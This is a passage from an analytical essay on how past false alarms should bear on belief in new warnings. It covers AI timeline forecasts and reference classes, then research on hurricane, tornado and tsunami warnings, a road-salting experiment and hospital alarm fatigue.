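*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, erred the other way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, its publisher, the AI Futures Project (2026), calculated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. So one recent group of forecasters was too early and two were too late. That pattern would be surprising if forecasters shared a large bias towards early dates, assuming they make the same errors about milestones as about human-level AI.

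Critics can reject that condition. Silva, in *We Have Been Here Before*, a blog post that compares current AI with the expert systems of the 1980s, argues that advocates in each boom saw a real ability in controlled conditions and underestimated how far it was from general competence. On this view, a forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still repeat the old mistake of inferring general ability from test scores. Silva's pattern is one writer's reading of selected booms, but it shows that scoring forecasters on test results leaves that inference unchecked. The most informative milestones would be whole jobs in ordinary workplaces, because doing those jobs is closer to general competence than scoring well on a test.

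Researchers could also ask several cohorts the same short-term questions each year and publish the errors by group. The survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a start, since it collects year-ahead forecasts of AI progress and can be repeated. Another test is to apply a new forecasting method to the information available in 1970. If the method would have predicted human-level AI by 1990, its users share at least one error with the old forecasters. If it would have given a date after 2026, the old failures are weak evidence against it, although its designers may have adjusted it to fit what they already knew.

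The transfer weight is how much one group's failures count against another group's forecast. On present evidence, a weight near either zero or one is hard to defend. Selection and publishing favour early dates in every period, so one group's failures are relevant to another's forecast, but they shouldn't count in full because cohorts disagree by decades and recent ones have missed in both directions.

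### Coffee and the choice of reference class

The widest version of the argument counts every past panic about something new, not just AI forecasts. According to the blogger algon33, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared fears of AI doom with old fears of coffee. The blogger also notes that Scott Alexander attacked this kind of argument and Daniel Jeffries defended it.

A single groundless fear proves only that some fears are groundless, which nobody disputes. The example is meant to bring many others to mind, such as the fears about comic books or video games, but people can also think of warnings that proved right. Physicians warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, and it did. People who take AI warnings seriously also argue from a single example when they cite Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed power from atoms in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard conceived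 the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake shows that confident denials can be wrong, but not how often they are.

A reference class is the set of cases used to judge a new case, and a fair reference class has to include warnings that came true. Suppose that of 100 innovations, 20 did serious harm and 80 were harmless. Critics had warned against 15 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones.

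| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 15 | 5 |
| No serious harm | 40 | 40 |

Here 73% of the warnings were false, yet a warning raises the probability of harm from 20% to 27%. The catalogue of missed AI dates includes only failures, and a similar list of these warnings would show 40 failures out of 40.

Deciding which warnings came true is also harder than it looks. algon33 argues that many famous alarmists were largely right: coffee houses did breed revolution, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce the habit of memorising long poems. The alarmists overstated the damage and missed the benefits, which algon33 thinks were greater. This scoring is generous, and algon33 gives no evidence for some of it, such as the claim that television destroyed people's ability to read complex works. But it shows that the coffee argument rests on an unstated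 choice about which prediction to score. An old pamphlet may be read as predicting that coffee houses would produce rebels, which was correct, or that they would destroy society, which was false.

Warnings that people acted on are also hard to score. Governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and companies repaired their software before the year 2000. Counting either warning as a false alarm would penalise the people who gave it for its success. But if we assume that action prevented a disaster whenever none occurred, no warning that people acted on could be refuted.

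Widening the class adds cohorts but reduces what they have in common. Critics of coffee and forecasters of AI share little beyond a possible human tendency to fear new things. Suppose this shared part of the error has a variance of 0.1, the cohort part 2.9 and the individual part 3, keeping the total at 6. A record of 100 panics with five critics each then gives a transfer weight of 0.74. But the weight applies to an average error that is likely to be small, and the correction removes only about 1% of the variance in the newcomer's error, compared with 9% for the three AI cohorts above. If the list leaves out warnings that came true, its average is biased, and the high weight carries most of that bias into the correction.

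A narrower reference class can be more useful if its members share a cause of error. One such class is warnings from people who profit when others believe them. Another is announcements of scientific breakthroughs that later fail outside the laboratory. An AI company's forecast may belong to both classes, while a forecast from an unpaid critic may belong to neither. Anyone who chooses a class should be able to name the shared cause and show that it also affects the new forecast.

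### Discarded theories and present ones

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether the failures of past theories count against current ones. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Larry Laudan (1981) listed once-successful theories about things that scientists now believe do not exist, such as phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning, and the ether, a medium supposed to carry light. Laudan used the list to argue that a theory's success does not show that it is approximately true. Many philosophers draw a further conclusion from such cases, that today's successful theories will probably be discarded too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction.

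In *Why the Pessimistic Induction Is a Fallacy*, Peter Lewis (2001) replied that the argument confuses the share of successful theories that are false (the false alarm ratio) with the share of false theories that are successful (the false alarm rate). Success is a good test of truth if few false theories succeed, even if most of the successful theories in some period were false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 past theories were true, and that 90% of true theories and 5% of false ones succeed. Then 18 true theories and 49 false ones would have succeeded, so 73% of the successful theories were false. If half of 1,000 present theories are true, the same success rates give 450 true successes and 25 false ones, so 95% of the successful theories are true.

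The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A method that produced mostly false alarms when human-level AI was far away could produce mostly correct ones when it is near, without becoming a more accurate test. Lewis's reply removes an objection, but it gives no reason to think that half of present theories are true. Defenders of AI forecasts likewise need separate evidence that human-level AI is near.

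In *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011), Ludwig Fahrbach estimated that at least 80% of all scientific work had taken place since 1950, and argued that the most successful theories had been stable throughout that time. Laudan's examples come mostly from the small share of work done earlier, so Fahrbach thought it a mistake to project their failure onto the present. A critic can answer that most science is always recent when science grows exponentially, and that a physicist in 1900 could have made the same argument shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics.

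Fahrbach's defence depends on the tests that theories passed in those decades, not just on the amount of work done. AI research has also grown enormously since Simon's time, but growth alone doesn't test a predicted date. Chemists can test a theory in the laboratory now, but a forecast of human-level AI for 2040 can't be tested directly beforehand. Only the forecast's shorter-term claims can build up the kind of record that Fahrbach relies on.

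## Responses to repeated false hurricane, tornado and tsunami warnings

Weather services repeatedly warn the same places, so researchers can observe what people do after a false alarm. People's behaviour doesn't show how much a false alarm should lower their credence in the next warning, and may not show how much it did. A family may think the next hurricane is just as likely to hit but stay at home because the last evacuation cost them a week's wages. Another family may trust the forecaster less but leave anyway because they have small children.

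The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to a warning because of earlier false alarms. Research on it goes back to experiments in which Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, threatened participants with a painful shock and then cancelled it. According to an article in the magazine Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible, and he published the results in a 1984 book, *Cry Wolf*.

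Breznitz's participants knew each time that the threatened event had not happened. Outside the laboratory, people often never learn whether the danger occurred nearby, and protecting themselves can mean hours of driving or days away from work. A loss of trust like the one he found may or may not change what they do.

### Two hurricanes on one coast

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the state's coast for Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina, so residents received the second order soon after a false alarm from the same official.

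In *Crying Wolf*, a talk to emergency managers, Dow (1998) described a survey that she and Susan Cutter began less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran. Their team interviewed 323 people at the entrances of large shops, including 128 in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach, the two South Carolina towns Dow discussed. The response rate was about 75%.

In those towns, 42% of respondents evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, which was the stronger storm. Earlier studies found rates of 90% or more in the most exposed places, so compliance was already low before the first false alarm. About 76% made the same decision both times. If these percentages all describe the same people, about 21% left only for Fran and about 3% left only for Bertha. The people most likely to have been deterred by an unnecessary evacuation are in that 3%.

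The survey can't rule out a larger effect. Fran was the more dangerous storm, and perhaps 70% would have evacuated for it if Bertha hadn't come first. Testing this would have required a comparison with a similar town that received an evacuation order only for Fran.

The reasons people gave also suggest that false alarms had a small effect. Asked about the next hurricane, about a third of respondents said they would leave, 21% said they would not, and 48% said it depended, mostly on the storm's strength and path and the chance of flooding. Only a few of those who would stay mentioned false alarms, though one complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often", and more of them thought their house was safe. Of those who would stay, 81% had also stayed for both Bertha and Fran, so a wasted evacuation could not have discouraged them. Dow was more worried about people who would never leave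 than about people put off by a false alarm.

Trust in officials was low, but more people left the second time the governor told them to. Between 15% and 18% of respondents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Fewer than 2% of those who answered "it depends" said their decision would depend on an official order. Dow and Cutter wrote that officials had lost a good deal of credibility, but they conducted all their interviews after both storms, so any comparison with earlier trust relied on memory.

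Other hurricane research is mixed. In a doctoral dissertation in psychology, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) cites evidence that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again, but also a study in which residents gave past false alarms as a reason for not evacuating.

### Near misses

For South Carolina, Bertha was also a near miss, an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports two studies of how near misses affect later decisions. In the first, people chose whether to buy flood insurance, and those who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy it. The effect appeared both in the general public and among people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters.

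Participants in the second study said whether they would evacuate from an approaching hurricane as the statistical probability of damage varied. Near-miss information still had a strong effect. According to a press release on Newswise, people who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were less willing to leave.

Dillon and her colleagues call this lowered sense of risk inappropriate, and Bayes' theorem supports them when a storm turns away at the last moment. Such a storm doesn't test the house, so a resident who already knows the probability of damage learns almost nothing more from the miss. But if a house has stood through high winds, its survival is some evidence that the building is sound.

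*Close encounters*, a later article by Dillon, distinguishes two ways of remembering a near miss. People may remember it as a disaster they avoided, which makes them feel resilient and less inclined to prepare, or as a disaster that almost happened, which makes them feel vulnerable and more inclined to prepare than those who feel resilient. For example, if trees happen to save a house from a mudslide, the owner may conclude that the house is in a safe place or that it was nearly destroyed.

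Dillon believes these memories change how dangerous people think the event would be, not how likely they think it is. If she is right, residents could become less willing to leave even if their credence in the next hurricane stays the same. Researchers who asked them only about evacuation might then wrongly conclude that they had stopped believing the forecast.

These experiments found that past escapes affected people's decisions, whereas Dow and Cutter found very little effect. One likely reason is that the South Carolina residents faced a stronger storm the second time, while an experimenter can hold the danger constant. Another is that the experiments asked for decisions about an imagined storm. People facing a real one can consult the latest forecast, television and neighbours, all of which may outweigh their memory of the last storm.

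### Tornado casualties and tornado surveys

The false alarm ratio for American tornado warnings varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used these differences in a statistical model of tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. With other factors in the model held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm ratio, roughly a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

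The result held when they calculated the false-alarm ratio over different areas and periods. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio during those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11% and injuries by 4% to 13%. These effects are large, given that surveys had barely detected any influence of false alarms. But casualties are an indirect measure of behaviour, because the model has no data on who heard a warning or took shelter.

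In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews with households in 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, each within a month of a tornado or tornado warning. They asked people what they had done and compared the answers with each county's official false alarm ratio, averaged over three years.

People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. In the model, each extra percentage point lowered the log odds of acting by 0.020, so ten extra points lowered the odds by about 18%. If half the residents of one county acted, the model would predict that about 45% would act in an otherwise similar county with a ratio ten points higher. Ten extra points had a larger effect on sheltering, lowering the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

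Not having a family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting on a warning by about as much as a 38-percentage-point increase in the county's false alarm ratio. However, families without a plan may have cared less about tornadoes to begin with.

Residents' estimates of how often warnings were false did not predict how they responded. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. The correlation between the perceived and official ratios was only 0.075, and the official ratio did not significantly predict the perceived one after controlling for other factors. People who trusted their local weather providers thought there were fewer false alarms.

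Part of the gap arises because people define "false alarm" differently. About 41% described an event that failed to develop as predicted, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, and some of them suspected lies. About 7% meant a test or malfunction of the sirens, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm for a tornado. The weather service also does not tell the public when a warning proves false. A resident who sees clear sky may think the warning was wrong even though a tornado touched down on the other side of the county.

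Trainor and colleagues called their result the first direct quantitative evidence linking the official false alarm ratio to protective behaviour, but urged significant caution in interpreting it. Everyone in a county has the same official ratio, so for the effect of false alarms the study is closer to 17 observations than to 804. The model also left out storm strength, which ranged from no tornado to some of the most violent tornadoes. A few counties with weak storms and high ratios could produce much of the pattern. The sample was unrepresentative too, since only 11% of people responded and the share over 65 was more than twice the counties' average.

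A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect in four surveys totaling 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Like Trainor's respondents, they overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the false alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio.

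Where perceptions did predict action, people who thought the false alarm ratio was higher were more likely to take shelter, contrary to the fable. People who thought tornado alerts were more accurate were also more likely to shelter, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms, trust the alerts more and take more precautions. If so, the false alarms may not have caused anyone to shelter.

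### How the two kinds of evidence can disagree

A fairly small change in behaviour can cause a large change in deaths. Suppose 1,000 people are in the path of a tornado that kills 1% of those who shelter and 5% of those who do not. If 80% shelter, 18 people die. If 70% shelter, 22 die, an increase of 22%. That increase is within the range Simmons and Sutter found, but a survey with fewer than 50 people per county, like Trainor's, could easily miss a ten-point difference in sheltering between two counties.

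The surveys by Lim and colleagues were large enough to detect a difference of that size, so small samples can't explain their result. But it is easier to measure in a survey whether people sheltered than how quickly they did so. By 2004, the average tornado warning came about 13 minutes ahead, according to figures LeClerc cites. Someone who spends eight of those minutes looking out of the window and checking the television may truthfully report that she took shelter. If false alarms mainly make people slower to shelter, they could raise the death toll without changing the share who say they sheltered.

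Surveys also reach only survivors, and people who ignored a warning may not like to admit it. Casualty records avoid both problems, but areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways that the model does not measure, such as how many houses have a good place to shelter. Such a difference could raise the death toll even if everyone responded to warnings the same way.

The actual false alarm ratio could affect people's behaviour even if they don't know what it is, because they can learn from experience without counting. After several evenings in the cellar when no tornado came, a person may go down more slowly at the next warning and still tell an interviewer that false alarms are rare. The cry-wolf effect would then be a habit rather than a belief about how reliable the warnings are. This would fit the results of Trainor and colleagues, though their study can't show that it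 happened.

### The road-salting experiment

An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of other differences between counties. In LeClerc's experiment, students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 salting the roads. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. The forecasts were real forecasts for two cities in Washington State. Small cash prizes gave participants a reason to protect their budget.

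Most participants also received advice from a computer program. The program recommended salt at different probabilities of freezing for different groups, which changed how often its advice was a false alarm. Temperatures reached freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Program advised salt at a freezing probability of at least | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Budget left after following all advice |
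|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $0 |

The false alarm rate is the share of the 42 nights without freezing on which the program wrongly advised salt. It fell from 90% at the lowest threshold to 19% at the highest. The false alarm ratio, the share of the program's warnings that were wrong, fell only from 68% to 53%, because the program also gave fewer correct warnings.

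Half of the groups that received advice also saw the probability of freezing each night. A control group saw only the temperature forecast. LeClerc analysed 354 of the 388 participants and excluded the rest, mostly because they did not seem to be taking the task seriously.

Participants rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely). LeClerc measured compliance by comparing their decisions with those of the control group. A compliance score of 1 means the advice made no difference on average, and a higher score means participants followed it more often than people who had never seen it would have by chance.

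| Threshold for advice | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

False alarms reduced trust only modestly. When LeClerc combined the two kinds of forecast, average trust was 2.76 at the lowest false alarm ratio and 2.33 at the highest. Compliance was highest at the two middle thresholds and fell at both ends. The group that received the fewest false alarms trusted the forecasts most but was hardly influenced by the advice, which had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

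LeClerc then compared two ways of improving the advice that used the 20% threshold. Raising the threshold to 30% removed 11 false alarms but did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. Adding the probability of freezing significantly improved compliance and decisions. The average expected cost per night fell from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for someone who followed the advice perfectly. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though the evidence for that increase was weaker.

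The costs in the game suggest why probabilities helped. When the chance of freezing is below 20%, the expected penalty is less than $1,000, so salting costs more than it saves. The program with the 10% threshold advised salting on 11 such nights, when its users would have done better to ignore it. But people who saw only the word "salt" couldn't tell those nights from the other 45 when it advised salting. A probability would have let them reject weak warnings and still act on strong ones.

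*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the experiment, reports that both very high and very low false alarm rates led to worse decisions, and that a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as calling false alarms a possible "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings. That cautious wording seems fair, because nobody in the experiment was in danger. The false alarm ratio also covered a narrow range, and even the group with the lowest ratio received more false warnings than correct ones.

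In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, participants who started with a series of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts became accurate. In the two-type model described earlier, one success more than made up for two failures, so these participants seem to have been less forgiving than Bayes' theorem recommends. They followed the computer's advice for an average of only three nights before giving up on it.

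Distrust of a forecaster can make people less careful or more careful, depending on whether they have learned to expect false alarms or misses. Nautilus describes a 2023 experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, in which people received ten forecasts of normal or extreme seasons and could spend points on protection. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than people with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of safety.

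### Tsunamis that are smaller than the forecast

Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, and most tornado warnings end without a tornado, but after a tsunami warning the wave often does arrive and is too small to do much harm. Hawaii evacuated its coasts in May 1986, after an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands, and again in October 1994, after one near the Kuril Islands. Small waves reached the islands both times, and the evacuations disrupted roads and businesses across the state. Both warnings were correct as warnings of a tsunami but false as warnings of a destructive one, and most residents would remember them as false.

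After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in February 2010, the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast tsunami waves of up to 3 metres on part of Japan's northeastern coast. Its gauges recorded a maximum of a little over 1 metre, and the agency apologised for overestimating.

Such disappointments are likely even if the forecasts are good. If the true height is equally likely to be above or below the forecast, half of all tsunamis will be smaller than people expected. If the agency instead announces the greatest height it expects anywhere along a stretch of coast, almost everyone will see a smaller wave than the one announced, and someone behind a sea wall may see nothing. A 1-metre wave can sweep a person off her feet, but a resident who watches it from a hill may remember only that the agency had forecast 3 metres. In Dillon's terms, she would remember the event as resilient.

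When a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the same coast on 11 March 2011, the agency first forecast waves of 3 metres for Iwate prefecture and 6 metres for Miyagi. The waves exceeded 10 metres in many places, and more than 18,000 people died or went missing. The false alarm of the year before may have contributed, since a resident who remembered it might have reasoned that a forecast of 3 metres meant a wave of 1 metre, and stayed where she was.

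One resident might have stayed because the 2010 warning led her to discount the next one, while her neighbour stayed because he believed the forecast and expected his 5-metre sea wall to stop a 3-metre wave. Both would have been in the same danger. The number of people who stayed therefore can't show how much the 2010 warning reduced trust in later ones. Researchers would also have to know what wave height people expected, what they remembered of 2010 and how high they thought their sea wall was.

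The Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025, also of magnitude 8.8, led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. In Japan, the agency again forecast waves of up to 3 metres, and the highest were again less than half that. On the Russian coast near the earthquake, the tsunami flooded the port of Severo-Kurilsk. People there therefore experienced a true alarm, while people in Japan experienced something that felt like a false one. A study of the earthquake's effect on later evacuations would have to compare people by what they had seen and heard locally.

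### Ratios, explanations and the cost of leaving

The actual false alarm ratio probably has some effect on what people do, but the evidence does not support a large and general one. The casualty data and Trainor's interviews showed an effect, Lim's larger surveys did not, and the controlled road-salting experiment showed a small one. The perceived ratio predicts behavior even less well. It did not predict protective action in Trainor's interviews, and in Lim's surveys people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter.

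Officials can also misjudge how many false alarms there have been. In October 2018, flash floods killed 15 people in the Aude, a department in southwest France. The alert was at orange, the second-highest level, for much of the night. An interior ministry spokesman said that people no longer took orange alerts seriously because the authorities used them so often. Adam (2020) reports in *VigiFlood*, a study of a game about flood warnings, that the Aude had had only three orange alerts for rain and floods that year. The last was a few days before the disaster, and the rain had probably soaked the ground and made the next flood worse, so residents who relaxed because little had happened after that alert did so when the danger was higher.

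What people learn after a false alarm may matter more than how many false alarms they have experienced. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie advises agencies to explain why a warning was false. She writes that people who understand the reason usually respond just as well to the next warning, although she distinguishes a single false alarm from a long series. The road-salting experiment fits part of this advice, since participants made better decisions when they could see how uncertain each forecast was.

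The content of the explanation for a false alarm also affects trust. Residents have little reason to distrust a forecaster when a hurricane given a 30% chance of hitting their town misses it, but they have good reason to distrust a siren they know is broken. Carnation, Washington, which is downstream of a large dam, had eight false alarms in four years. Nautilus reports that the first sounded for more than 40 minutes in July 2020, after a crew working on the system accidentally set it off. A recorded voice told residents that the dam had failed, and cars filled the road out of town. Residents soon learned the cause, but it did not reassure them about the system.

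The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. One resident, Collienne Becker, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the false alarms helped the town's senior centre learn its evacuation procedures better. A false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 also divided people. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time. These individual accounts can't show which reaction is more common.

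The burden of the last evacuation is the hardest of the four influences to isolate. Mackie notes, citing Breznitz, that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish and think their preparations were wasted. In the road-salting game, every false alarm that a participant obeyed cost $1,000, and LeClerc thinks people abandoned the advice because they felt they were wasting money. But a difficult evacuation does not always keep people at home the next time. The only road off Hilton Head jammed during the evacuation for Bertha, yet Dow found that the island's residents were more likely than those of Myrtle Beach to evacuate for both storms.

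The burden of evacuating can keep people at home even if they believe the next warning as much as the last. Loss of trust can also keep them at home, and the mayor of Carnation would have found an empty evacuation site in either case. Distinguishing between the two requires asking residents how likely they thought it was that the dam had failed.

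## Responses to hospital alarms that are mostly false

Nurses in intensive care hear alarms all day, and researchers can time their response to each one, whereas coastal residents may go years between hurricane warnings. Hospitals call it alarm fatigue when staff who hear very many alarms respond slowly or not at all. The term covers cases where a nurse doubts the alarm, is busy with another patient, or no longer notices the sound.

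### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm or shows a message when a measurement stays outside its set limits for a few seconds. It also runs a program that checks the heart's electrical signal for dangerous rhythms. Ordinary movement, such as brushing one's teeth, can cause a false alarm by producing a signal that looks like a lethal rhythm.

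According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately set monitors to a low specificity, which means a high false alarm rate. The usual reason is that a missed cardiac arrest is far worse than a wasted trip to the bedside. But even detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, as Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*. A bedside monitor is especially prone to this because it makes many checks. If it checks a patient once a minute for ten days, catches the patient's one crisis and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks, it will give one true alarm and about 144 false ones.

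For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists judged the 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythms that the hospital considered important enough for an audible alarm, and found that 88.8% were false.

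| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (like tachycardia but slower) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 96.7% |

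One patient with an unusually weak signal in most of the monitor's leads accounted for 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of everyone else's must have been false too. The last column gives false alarm ratios, although Drew and colleagues call them false positive rates. The study examined only times when an alarm went off, so it can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

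Even a true alarm may not call for treatment. Guidelines recommend treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for this rhythm. Only 12 of those episodes lasted that long, and all 12 were life-threatening. Roughly one in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms, true or false, therefore signalled an emergency.

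Some of the excess alarms came from settings nobody had changed. One patient's heart rate averaged between 130 and 135, and the alarm limit was 130. The resulting alarms, together with repeated alarms for the patient's constant irregular rhythm, averaged 211 an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 would have stopped many of them.

### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American medical centre died after a cardiac arrest. Several low-heart-rate alarms had gone off beforehand, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal investigators' conclusion that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

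The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about the problem three years later. Its announcement, *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), reported 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries in the Commission's database. ECRI (2013), a non-profit that studies medical safety, lists 98 events for January 2009 to June 2012, including five in which patients needed extra care or a longer stay. A Food and Drug Administration database had more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years.

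Neither count shows how often staff disbelieved a true alarm. The totals are too low because hospitals are known to underreport such events, but "alarm-related" also includes problems other than alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* mentions devices that sound alike and default settings that nobody changes, as well as failures to respond.

### Nurses on video

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) studied whether earlier alarms slow nurses down. They put up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and recorded 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly described the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 12.9% were actionable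 in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward.

The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the patient's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
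|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, nurses generally answered more slowly as alarms accumulated. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but after 80 alarms the slowest quarter of responses took nearly an hour or more. Ward nurses seem to have kept answering some alarms promptly while leaving others for a very long time.

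This fits alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. The highest group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours probably has more to do, and may be caring for a sicker or more restless child.

The group's later, larger study used 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. HealthDay reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms (about 0.4%) were critical. The median response time was 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. They responded a little more slowly with each hour of the shift, and faster when they had only one patient.

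Bonafide told HealthDay, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, that the nurses were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". Nurses also came sooner when no family member was with the child, in 6.3 minutes instead of 11.7, possibly because they expected a relative who was there to call for help. But two nurse researchers, Azizeh Sowan and Charles Reed, called the long response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital.

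The one-minute figure favours Bonafide's interpretation, though 50 alarms is a small sample. Nurses who take ten minutes to respond to most alarms but one minute to respond to critical ones still partly believe the monitor, and they must be combining the alarm with other information about the patient. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) also found that nurses use clinical details and context to decide how to respond.

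Emergency departments show a similar pattern. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. The paper's estimates imply that an extra 100 alarms an hour would delay confirmation by less than a second for a high-severity alarm and by about 21 seconds for a low-severity one. However, staff can silence some alarms from a central station, so confirming an alarm doesn't necessarily mean looking at the patient.

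### Answering alarms as often as they are true

Laboratory experiments can set the share of alarms that are true and remove other clues. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of all alarms. About 10% of participants answered every alarm or none.

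Matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it is a poor policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a share *p* of alarms is true, a needless response costs *F* and a missed event costs *M*. The expected loss per alarm is

- (1 − *p*)*F* for someone who answers every alarm
- *pM* for someone who answers none
- *p*(1 − *p*)*F* + (1 − *p*)*pM* for someone who answers a share *p* of them at random

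The loss from matching is a weighted average of the other two, so it can never be lower than both. The table shows the losses if 10% of alarms are true and a needless response counts as a loss of 1.

| Policy | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answer none | 0.1 | 10 |
| Answer 10% at random | 0.18 | 9.1 |

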